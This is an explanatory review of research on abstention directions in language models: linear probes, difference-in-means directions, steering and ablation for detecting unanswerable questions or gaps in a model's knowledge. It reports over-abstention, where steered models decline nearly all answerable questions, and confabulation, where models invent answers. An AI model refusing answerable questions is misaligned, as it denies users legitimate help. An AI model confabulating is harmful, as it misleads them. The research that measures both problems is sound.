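# Abstention directions in language models: probing for "I don't know" and steering it

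## What an abstention direction is and how one is measured

An abstention direction is a direction in a language model's internal state. Pushing the state along this direction makes the model more or less likely to decline a question. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the behaviour with two questions: "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?", whose answer is Jane Austen, and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which has no answer because the novel does not exist.

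When asked about Austen's novel, a model may give the right name, give a wrong one, or decline unnecessarily. For *Starlight Reverie*, there is no right name to give. The model can abstain, meaning it declines to answer, perhaps by saying "I don't know" or asking which book the user means. Or it can confabulate (many papers call this hallucination), meaning it names an author in a fluent, specific sentence without any basis. The two questions differ only in the title, so if a model treats them differently, the difference must come from how it processes the title. Researchers have looked for that difference in the numbers the model computes before it produces the first word of its reply, and have then altered those numbers to see whether the reply changes.

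### Four labels for a question and its answer

A study of this kind needs two groups of questions to compare, and a good deal of confusion enters at this point, because at least four different labels can define the groups:

- The question is unanswerable. Nobody could answer it as posed, or the text that comes with it does not contain the answer.
- The model lacks the answer. An answer exists, but this particular model does not have it, which makes the question an unknown question for that model.
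- The model's answer would be wrong. This is a relation between what the model outputs and how the world is.
- The model in fact abstains. This is a piece of behaviour, whatever the reason for it.

The labels overlap heavily, which is presumably why papers switch between them, but they can differ in ordinary cases. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) includes a test item that pairs the question of when the NBA added the three-point line with a passage about a soccer league. The question counts as unanswerable because the passage does not give the date, but many models could give the year from memory. A model can also lack the answer and guess it correctly.

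The questions a model answers wrongly can be very different from the ones it declines. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 declined questions concerned events after the model's training cutoff. On 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, the model was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. A classifier trained to predict wrong answers and one trained to predict abstention would therefore learn from very different groupings of the same questions.

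Itai and colleagues sort their questions by whether the question calls for abstention. Kazei, in the comparison that matters most for abstention, sorts questions by what the model did. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, use both criteria. They kept only prompts that all six of their models declined and close variants that all six answered. This separates the groups cleanly, but because the groups differ in both the kind of question and the kind of reply, they cannot on their own show which of the two the resulting direction follows.

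### Three causes of abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and traces it to three causes. The query may be ambiguous or incomplete, or may ask for something that no person or model could know. The model may know too little to be confident in its answer. Or answering may conflict with human values, because the answer would be harmful or the user is asking for the model's personal opinions. In the survey's scheme, outright failure on any one of these counts is enough for the model to abstain completely.

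Itai and colleagues built question pairs for each cause. For the query, one question asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has several answers, and the other asks when the 2006 film of that name came out, which has one. For human values, they pair a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Their pair for the model's knowledge is the one about the two novels, which fits its category a little awkwardly because nobody can answer a question about a novel that does not exist. Using such a question to stand in for a gap in the model's knowledge assumes that the model represents an invented title much as it represents a real but very obscure one. A direction derived from invented names may not respond to real facts that the model never learned.

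Research on abstention directions began with safety refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that safety refusal has its own direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token.

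Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream for later layers to read, unless one of them deletes it.

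A researcher who adds a vector to the residual stream is therefore doing what every layer does, so later layers may be able to read it. The coordinates also have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and leave the behaviour unchanged. A property such as "this question has no answer" may thus be spread thinly over all the coordinates and still be clearly detectable along one direction, which is why researchers look at directions instead of individual coordinates.

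Researchers usually look for the direction at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced anything. Each position can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last position can reflect the entire question. Kazei records 29 vectors there for each question (the embedding and the output of 28 layers), each of 2,048 numbers. Lavi and colleagues use the few formatting tokens that follow the user's text in a chat model, and treat every combination of layer and position as a separate candidate.

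### Reading a direction and moving along it

Write h for the activation at the chosen layer and position. A linear probe is a simple classifier on h, usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the probability that the example belongs to the group of interest, such as unanswerable questions. The dot product w·h multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight and sums the results, and b shifts the boundary. Training picks the w and b that maximize the probability of the training examples' correct labels. The trained vector w is the probe's direction.

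With 2,048 coordinates and a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, so accuracy on the training examples is not evidence of an abstention direction. Kazei therefore first compresses the activations to 16 dimensions and then scores the probe only on questions held out of training.

The difference-in-means direction needs no fitting. Take the average activation over the group that calls for abstention, subtract the average over the group that does not, and divide by the length of the result:

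r = mean(h over unanswerable) − mean(h over answerable)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The score h·r̂ measures how far a new activation h lies along the unit vector r̂, and a threshold on this score turns it into a classifier. Computing a direction takes few examples, and Itai and colleagues use 64 pairs for each of theirs. Lavi and colleagues choose from many candidate directions. They add each one to the activations in turn and keep the one that most raises the probability that the model begins to write "unanswerable", the word their prompt prescribes for questions that cannot be answered. Because they select the direction for its effect on the output, a later finding that it influences the output is partly to be expected.

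Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + α r̂

A positive α should make abstention more likely and a negative α less likely. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

Ablation sets the score to exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same projection for a probe's direction under the name "amnesic probing".

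The strength α is in the units of the activations, whose size varies enormously between models and layers, so its values cannot be compared across papers. The size of the push relative to the length of the activation is more informative. Lavi and colleagues use values from −2 to 2. Itai and colleagues get their clearest results at 16 on the model Qwen3-4B, and find that at 32 more than a tenth of the responses can collapse into repetition and similar failures. Kazei pushes by as much as 3,000, but the activations at that point have an average length of about 1,640.

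### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activation consisted of only two numbers. Two answerable questions give the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), and two unanswerable ones give (4, 3) and (5, 2). The averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 2.5), so the difference in means is (3, 1). Dividing this by its length, √10 or about 3.16, gives the unit vector r̂ ≈ (0.95, 0.32).

The answerable questions score about 1.6 and 2.2 along this direction, and the unanswerable ones score about 4.7 and 5.4. A natural threshold is about 3.5, the score of the point midway between the two averages, (3, 2).

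Suppose a new question produces the activation (2, 2). Its score is 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.32, or about 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the classifier labels the question answerable. Steering with α = 2 moves the activation to about (3.9, 2.6). Because r̂ has length one, the score rises by exactly 2, to about 4.5, which is above the threshold. In a real model, the later layers would then work from a state that resembles the unanswerable cases, but only an experiment can show whether the model would decline to answer.

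Ablating the direction from the original point subtracts 2.53 × r̂, which is (2.4, 0.8), and leaves (−0.4, 1.2), with a score of zero. Ablating the steered point gives the same result, because steering changed only the component that ablation removes. The answerable questions score around 2, so a score of zero puts the ablated point further out on the answerable side than any of them. If a model answers more freely after ablation, it may have lost the information, or the ablation may have acted as a negative push.

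Suppose the second coordinate represents the length of the question. The unanswerable questions in the example happen to be longer on average, 2.5 against 1.5, so a quarter of the total weight in the difference in means, (3, 1), is on length. If the new question at (2, 2) is padded with words until its activation is (2, 6), its score becomes about 3.8 and the classifier labels it unanswerable, although its answerability hasn't changed. Steering has the same problem, because each push toward "unanswerable" is also a small push toward "long".

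Choosing answerable and unanswerable questions with the same average length avoids this problem. If the unanswerable questions had been (4, 2) and (5, 1), the difference in means would have been (3, 0), with no length component. Itai and colleagues say they use minimal pairs, prompts that differ only in the phrase that makes one of them call for abstention, because any other difference between the two groups can end up in the direction.

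Fitting a probe does not avoid this problem. On the original four points, a logistic regression with little regularisation settles near (0.71, 0.71), giving length as much weight as the other coordinate, because the sum of the two coordinates is 3 for both answerable questions and 7 for both unanswerable ones. The probe's direction and the difference in means are about 27 degrees apart in this toy case. On the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei measured an angle of 63 degrees between them. There the problem lay with the difference in means, which had absorbed the topic and recency of the questions, while the probe concentrated on the wording that opens the model's refusals. A model's abstention direction therefore depends on the method used to find it as well as on the model.

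Probing doesn't show whether a model uses the information a probe can read. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task didn't require. The usual test, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes step by step, is to delete the information and check that performance falls more than it does after deleting an equal amount at random. A model can also carry the signal without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain.

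### Accuracy, AUC and the two abstention rates

Classifiers and interventions need different measures. A classifier's accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, depends on the mix of examples. In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B either declined or wrongly answered 549 questions. It answered 402 of them wrongly, so a classifier that always predicts a wrong answer would be right 73% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, is 50% for such a classifier and 87% for Kazei's probe.

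AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Kazei's probe has an AUC of 0.944. AUC can overstate how well a method works in practice, because a direction that ranks the questions well can still classify them badly if the threshold is poorly chosen.

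For the model's behaviour, the two quantities of interest are these:

abstention rate = questions that call for abstention and get it / all questions that call for abstention

over-abstention rate = answerable questions on which the model abstains / all answerable questions

In most of this work, another language model reads each reply and labels it as an abstention or not. This yes-or-no label is too coarse for some replies. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a model outputs some form of "I don't know" and then gives an answer anyway. The judge must still label such a reply as an abstention or not.

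The names of the rates also vary. The definitions above are those of Itai and colleagues. In their survey, Wen and colleagues define "abstention rate" as the share of all questions on which the model abstains, so it can rise just because a test set contains more unanswerable questions. They call the over-abstention rate the "over-conservativeness score". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, uses "abstention recall" for what Itai and colleagues call the abstention rate.

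A model's accuracy does not determine either rate. In *AbstentionBench*, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had the highest average accuracy, 0.81, but an abstention recall of 0.46. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had a slightly lower accuracy, 0.78, but a higher recall, 0.66. Most of the models seldom declined questions they should have answered, so over-abstention may seem like a minor problem.

Over-abstention, which is declining to answer answerable questions, matters more once a model is steered. A model that declines every question has an abstention rate of 100% on unanswerable questions, and only its over-abstention rate, also 100%, reveals the problem. The steering experiments of Lavi and colleagues came close to this. At a steering strength of 2, their models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones.

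## Probes that detect unanswerable questions

Researchers can produce unanswerable questions by giving the model a passage and asking about something the passage does not contain. The label, answerable or unanswerable, then depends only on the prompt, so it is easy to check by reading and easy to produce for thousands of examples. Much of the probing work on abstention therefore uses reading-comprehension questions.

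### The first probes

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model that confabulates an answer still represents the question as unanswerable. They tested three instruction-following models of the time (Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, with 11 to 30 billion parameters) on three datasets that later studies have kept using:

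- SQuAD 2.0 pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that people wrote about them, including some that the paragraph only seems to answer. One asks which architecture came after Early Gothic, but the paragraph covers only what came before it.
- Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. To make a query unanswerable, Slobodkin and colleagues paired it with the most similar paragraph of the same Wikipedia article that annotators had not marked as holding the answer.
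- MuSiQue has questions that require several facts, such as the county in which a person was born, where one paragraph gives the town and another the county. In the unanswerable versions, a similar but unhelpful paragraph takes the place of at least one that the question needs.

They first changed only the prompt. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) with recall R (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged):

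F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a plain instruction to answer, Flan-T5-xxl scored 37.3 on SQuAD, 5.7 on Natural Questions and 8.2 on MuSiQue, because it almost always gave an answer. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the scores rose to 91.5, 85.6 and 74.7. A hint in the prompt can hardly teach a model to compare a question with a passage, so the models must already have been able to do this. The hint also lowered exact-match scores on answerable questions by an average of 7.1% across the models.

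The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the first token of the reply, trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples per dataset. With the plain prompt, it reached F1 scores between 75.5 and 90.4. The hint had greatly changed the models' behaviour but barely changed most of the probe's scores. When Slobodkin and colleagues plotted the activations, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered anyway lay between the answerable questions and the ones it had declined.

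The study's weak baseline makes these scores look more impressive than they are. The baseline probes read the first layer, before any context has entered the activation, and scored between 15 and 48. Given the mix of questions in the test sets, a rule that calls every question unanswerable would do much better, with an F1 of about 67 on SQuAD, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue. The main probes beat this rule comfortably on SQuAD and MuSiQue, but only by about 4 to 6 points on Natural Questions.

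The weak baseline matters more for the transfer results. Slobodkin and colleagues tested each probe on the two datasets it was not trained on and found that F1 fell but stayed well above the first-layer scores. They concluded that the probes had largely found an abstract representation of answerability. But a probe could beat the first-layer scores without beating the trivial rule, so this comparison alone does not establish their conclusion.

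They also erased the information about answerability, using a method that changes the activations as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from detecting that information. They applied this method to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, only at the first token of the reply. The model's F1 at declining unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the erasure did some general damage. Without a random-deletion control, it is hard to tell how much of the first drop is specific to answerability, but the model probably used at least some of the information the probe detected.

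### Selecting a direction by its effect on the output

Lavi and colleagues kept these three datasets and added RepLiQA, whose questions concern documents that people wrote for the purpose and that do not appear on the web. From each dataset they drew 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, and split them into 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Their models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The method has four steps:

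1. Compute a difference-in-means direction from the training examples for every layer and formatting token. Llama has 32 layers, so five token positions, for instance, would give 160 candidates.
2. Add each candidate at its full length to the activations of the validation examples, and record the probability p that the next token is "un", the first piece of the prescribed reply "unanswerable". The candidate's score is the average of log(p / (1 − p)). If adding a candidate raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 on some example, its log-odds there rise from about −2.2 to 0. Keep the candidate with the highest average.
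3. Score each new question by projecting its activation onto the chosen direction, without any steering.
4. Choose a threshold on the validation set. Each possible threshold flags some share of the unanswerable questions (the true positive rate, TPR) and some share of the answerable ones (the false positive rate, FPR). Take the one that minimizes √((1 − TPR)² + FPR²), the distance from a perfect classifier.

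A threshold that flags 80% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones has a distance of 0.25, so it would beat one that flags 95% and 40%, which has a distance of 0.40. The rule weights the two error rates equally, regardless of which kind of question is more common in practice.

For Llama, the second step picked layer 16 at the last token on all four datasets. For Gemma, it picked layer 26 or 27 of 48. These locations are plausible because a model's abstract representation of its input tends to be in the middle layers.

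### Results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the direction flagged 83.6% of unanswerable questions on Llama and 81.9% on Gemma. A logistic regression did slightly better, at 87.0% and 86.4%. Both methods usually flagged more unanswerable questions than the models declined. On RepLiQA, for example, Llama declined only 41.9% of unanswerable questions even though the prompt included instructions for declining, while the direction flagged 96.1%.

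Lavi and colleagues report that on datasets not used to fit the methods, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 points and the direction's by only 7.4. This makes the direction look better than it is, because recall on unanswerable questions doesn't count answerable questions wrongly flagged as unanswerable. On Llama, the direction from SQuAD flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but classified only 16.4% of the answerable ones as answerable.

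Macro-average F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, so false alarms lower it too. The values below for unseen datasets are averages of Lavi and colleagues' results over the twelve pairs in which the training and test datasets differ.

| Macro-average F1 | Llama, same dataset | Llama, unseen dataset | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
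| Direction, original threshold | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction, recalibrated threshold | – | 81.8 | – | 79.2 |

With the original thresholds, the direction outperforms the classifier by only 3 or 4 points on unseen datasets. On MuSiQue, the classifier is ahead by about 12 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma.

In the last row, Lavi and colleagues keep the direction but choose the threshold again on the validation set of the dataset they are testing. The direction then does almost as well as one derived from the target dataset, averaging 2.6 points lower. With the SQuAD direction on MuSiQue, the share of answerable questions that Llama's classifier passes rises from 16.4% to 77.2%, and recall on unanswerable ones falls from 97.9% to 76.7%. The direction already ranked the questions reasonably well, but MuSiQue questions of both kinds score higher than SQuAD questions, so the old threshold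 was too low. A threshold set on MuSiQue is too high for SQuAD and flags only 18.5% of its unanswerable questions. MuSiQue questions may score higher because answering them requires combining several paragraphs, but the experiment does not test this.

One entry behind the recalibrated averages is uncertain. Llama's Natural Questions direction scores 77.1 on MuSiQue in the published heatmap, but its class scores in the preprint by Lavi and colleagues average 57.9. Using the preprint's values for that direction would lower Llama's average by about two points, which would not change the overall conclusion.

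A bigger problem is that only the direction gets a new threshold, when the classifier may have needed one just as much. After training on MuSiQue, the classifier flagged only 11.4% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions on Llama, the same failure that recalibration fixed for the direction. The direction's 81.8 and the classifier's 65.9 are therefore not directly comparable, because only the direction used labelled examples from the target dataset.

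### Why a selected direction might transfer better

There is still good reason to expect a difference-in-means direction to transfer. A logistic regression can put a lot of weight on traces of how the dataset's makers picked the replacement paragraphs, if those traces separate the two classes. Difference in means also picks up these traces, but it cannot give them more weight just because they are reliable in the training set.

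The selection step adds a second reason. If a candidate direction had no effect on later layers, adding it would not make "unanswerable" more likely, so it would not be selected. The selected direction must therefore contain something that affects the model's reply, and that reply is the same word in all four datasets. But selection chooses among whole vectors, so it does not remove the irrelevant parts of the selected direction, which can still shift the scores from one dataset to another.

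It is unclear how much each reason contributes, because the comparison with logistic regression changes both how the direction is computed and how it is selected. Two studies from 2026 clarify this a little.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared a difference-in-means direction with two trained methods: a small network that edits the activations, and LoRA, which trains a small set of changes to the model's weights. They also chose the direction's layer by steering, picking the one where its effect on the output rises fastest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the direction classified 82.5% of cases correctly within a dataset, compared with 84.2% for the trained network and 91.2% for LoRA. On other datasets, the direction's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, while the trained methods fell by 16.4 and 22.2 points and did worse than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient. The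 ranking reversed in the same way on two smaller Qwen models and on Mistral-7B. This is consistent with the trained methods learning quirks of their training dataset, but Luo and colleagues reset the threshold on each new dataset only for the direction, which may explain some of its advantage.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used logistic regression and chose the layer by classification performance, without any steering. Their six models are much newer and include Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.90 on every model. Average AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, so they did worse on the other dataset but still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well.

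This suggests that much of the classifier's collapse in the earlier experiment came from its threshold, and that selection by causal effect isn't necessary for transfer between reading-comprehension datasets. It doesn't show that the two methods transfer equally well, because the experiments used different models and versions of the datasets. Measuring both methods' AUC at the same layer of the same model, on the same pairs of datasets, would show whether they do.

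There is stronger evidence that these probes detect more than vocabulary. In Kamiński and colleagues' version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with all the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with one of them replaced. A classifier that uses only word frequencies scores 0.48 on this dataset, about chance.

### What moving thresholds mean in practice

Anyone who uses such a direction on their own documents needs to recalibrate the published threshold. Lavi and colleagues do this with 800 labelled examples per dataset. Fewer might be enough, but someone must still read and label them, and do so again when the type of document changes.

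Luo and colleagues avoid labels by setting the threshold at the median score of the new questions. This works because exactly half of their questions are unanswerable. If only 10 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, the median threshold would still flag 50, including at least 40 of the 90 answerable ones, even if the direction ranked every question perfectly. Setting the threshold without labels requires knowing roughly how many of the questions are unanswerable, and in most applications nobody knows this in advance.

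Prompting a model is often competitive with probing it. When Luo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether the passage contained enough information, it was right 85.6% of the time on SQuAD, the same as the direction. The direction was more accurate on RepLiQA (95.2% against 87.0%) and much more accurate on a curated version of MuSiQue (79.3% against 58.9%). Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other datasets to decide when a model should abstain. The probes worked better than no intervention but worse than adding one line to the prompt.

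In conversations, changing a probe's threshold may not help. Kamiński and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a user reveals the details of a task one at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. On three of four models, probes trained on single questions had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers. Below 0.5, turns with missing information tended to score lower than turns with enough, and moving the threshold cannot fix that ranking. Probes trained on the dialogues worked, but no better than a classifier that uses only the words of the user's messages.

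### Questions without a passage

Lavi and colleagues also applied their reading-comprehension directions to questions that come with no passage. SelfAware contains questions that are unanswerable because, for example, they are philosophical or subjective, or scientists disagree on the answer. F1 on these questions was between 46 and 57 before recalibration and between 71 and 79 after it, depending on the source of the direction. CREPE contains online forum questions that rest on false assumptions. Recalibrated F1 on CREPE was only 59 to 62, while random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test.

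The SelfAware result could mean that one direction covers both missing text and questions that no one can answer. But SelfAware's answerable questions come from trivia collections, and its makers obtained the unanswerable ones separately, so the two halves differ in style. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies could separate them with an AUC of 0.94. Probes trained on SelfAware also detect something other than wording, because they still scored between 0.81 and 0.92 after the researchers removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict.

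It is not yet clear whether this remaining signal is the one for missing text. Kamiński and colleagues compared the difference-in-means directions for three kinds of question: those about passages, those in mathematics, and those no one can answer. In all six models, the directions for passages and mathematics were closer to each other than either was to the direction for questions no one can answer. Rescaling the activations to account for how much the coordinates vary together removed this extra separation.

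*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) instead measured how far a question's activation lies from the centre of the activations for its question type. This distance separated unanswerable mathematics questions from answerable ones, but it did not separate factual questions about future events or invented entities from ordinary factual questions. The test on Llama used only ten factual questions, so it is very weak evidence that there is no difference.

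### Errors in the labels

A probe's accuracy also depends on whether the labels are right. Lavi and colleagues read 100 questions that their direction had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. Ungrammatical or ambiguous wording caused 6 errors, and a missing document title caused the other 3.

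Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in Natural Questions. Such errors are to be expected there because Slobodkin and colleagues built the unanswerable examples by pairing questions with very similar paragraphs from the same article, which may contain the answer even if no annotator marked it. For example, one question labeled unanswerable is where in the body the ileum is, but its paragraph describes the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine.

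The direction misclassifies about a fifth of the Natural Questions test set. If 18 of every 50 errors there are wrong labels, at least about 7% of the test set is mislabelled. The direction's true accuracy is not necessarily 7 points higher, because Lavi and colleagues inspected only the apparent failures, and some apparent successes may be matches with wrong labels.

### Missing from the passage, or unknown to the model

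Even a perfect probe for these datasets would detect whether the passages contain the answer, not whether the model knows it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages and prompts a model to answer only from them. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers if it had no passages, but replied that it did not have enough information if the retrieved passages lacked the answer. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, but declined in all 147 runs with three true but irrelevant passages. A probe for passage sufficiency should flag all 147 of those inputs as unanswerable, although the model could have answered most of the questions from memory.

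RepLiQA's documents are not on the web, so a model should have no prior knowledge of their contents. The direction that Lavi and colleagues derived from RepLiQA on Llama still classifies 96.7% of the dataset's answerable questions as answerable. This is correct, because the passages supply the answers. To test for gaps in a model's own knowledge, researchers have to remove the passage and label each question by whether that particular model can answer it.

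## Probes that predict whether the model knows the answer

When a question comes without a passage, researchers can't label it just by reading it, because whether a model can give Thabo Mbeki's year of birth, for example, depends on the model. Instead, they put each question to the model, grade its answers against a reference, and use the grade as the label. They then train a probe to predict that grade from activations taken before the model starts its answer.

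The labels used to train a probe are specific to one model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked six open models which country various cities are in. The weakest was right 45.8% of the time and the strongest 80.3%, so the strongest must have correctly answered many questions that the weakest got wrong. Researchers therefore have to grade each model's answers and train a separate probe for it.

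Researchers can grade one answer to a question as right or wrong, or sample many answers and record the share that are right. The share separates facts the model gets right every time from those it gets right occasionally, but neither label quite measures knowledge. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with a good counterexample, the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100. Since 74 of those numbers are composite, a model that picked a number at random would be right about three quarters of the time and would seem to know the answer fairly well.

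### Training a model to predict "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic called the probability that a model knows the answer P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Their models wrote 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 answers were correct, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The researchers added an extra output to the model at the last token of the question and trained it to predict these labels.

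"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained the whole model, along with an added output, to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. P(IK) is therefore not a probe of fixed activations, and the training may have created part of the signal instead of just reading it.

With the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. Adding three more tasks to the training data, including LAMBADA, raised the AUC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was still not in the training data.

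P(IK) also changed when the prompt included relevant text. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had not trained it on questions with articles. P(IK) thus seems to estimate whether the model can answer the prompt as given, either from memory or from the supplied text. This is some evidence that the same signal reflects both missing text and missing knowledge, at least in a model fine-tuned to predict its own success.

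### Estimating knowledge about an entity

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces KEEN, a probe that uses only the name of a person, place or work to predict how many questions about it the model will answer correctly. It doesn't see the questions or change the model's weights. Gottesman and Geva collected 3,472 names, with about five questions on each, and recorded the share of each name's questions that the model answered correctly. They then gave the model the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name, averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up, and trained a logistic probe to predict the share from that average.

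Across six models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual shares, so the probe accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. Views of the name's Wikipedia page had a correlation of at most 0.32, so the probe was measuring more than fame. The probe's advantage over page views could be much smaller on a second task, predicting how much of a generated biography was accurate. For the model Vicuna 13B, the probe had a correlation of 0.66 and the logarithm of page views had one of 0.65.

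The model also hedged more often, for example by replying "I don't know", about names with lower scores. This links the scores to abstention, but only by correlation.

Gottesman and Geva then changed what the model knew by fine-tuning LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18, though they did not retrain the probe.

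For 85 other subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 after fine-tuning, but the probe's scores hardly changed. When Gottesman and Geva copied the subject's activations from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned to almost its original level. The activations still contained the facts, but later layers failed to extract them. A probe that reads a middle layer can therefore detect knowledge that the model has but cannot use in its answers.

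KEEN does not identify which facts the model is missing. A user cannot tell from a score of 55% for Napoleon whether the model can name his military academy, which is the information required to decide whether it should abstain.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replaced the grade with a measure of agreement. The model writes ten answers to a question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

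H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0. Five with one meaning, three with another and two with a third give about 1.03. Kossen and colleagues split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the model's activations, trying those at the end of the question and those at the end of an answer. Training requires no reference answers, so any list of questions works, and a trained probe needs one pass through the model instead of ten sampled answers.

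Kossen and colleagues report that their entropy probes transferred to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness. They argue that this is because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy still worked better than the probes. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds the probes into an error detector for systems that retrieve documents, cites a precision loss of about 10% from using them.

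The main weakness of semantic entropy probes is that they are designed to predict consistency, so they are useful for abstention only where a model's errors are inconsistent. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital ten times out of ten, its answers have an entropy of zero, and the training labels put this mistake in the same class as a well-known fact.

### A correctness direction from trivia questions

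Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues again used correctness labels. They computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the last token of the question, subtracting the mean for questions a model went on to answer wrongly from the mean for those it answered correctly.

Their six models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They used 60,000 TriviaQA questions, reserving 10,000 for choosing the layer. To test transfer, they built sets of questions about the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people, Olympic gold medals and simple arithmetic, and also used GSM8K.

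AUC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 for Mistral 7B, and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Because AUC differs little between layers on the plateau, the 70B result doesn't mean that the largest model computes the signal only at the end. About 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set.

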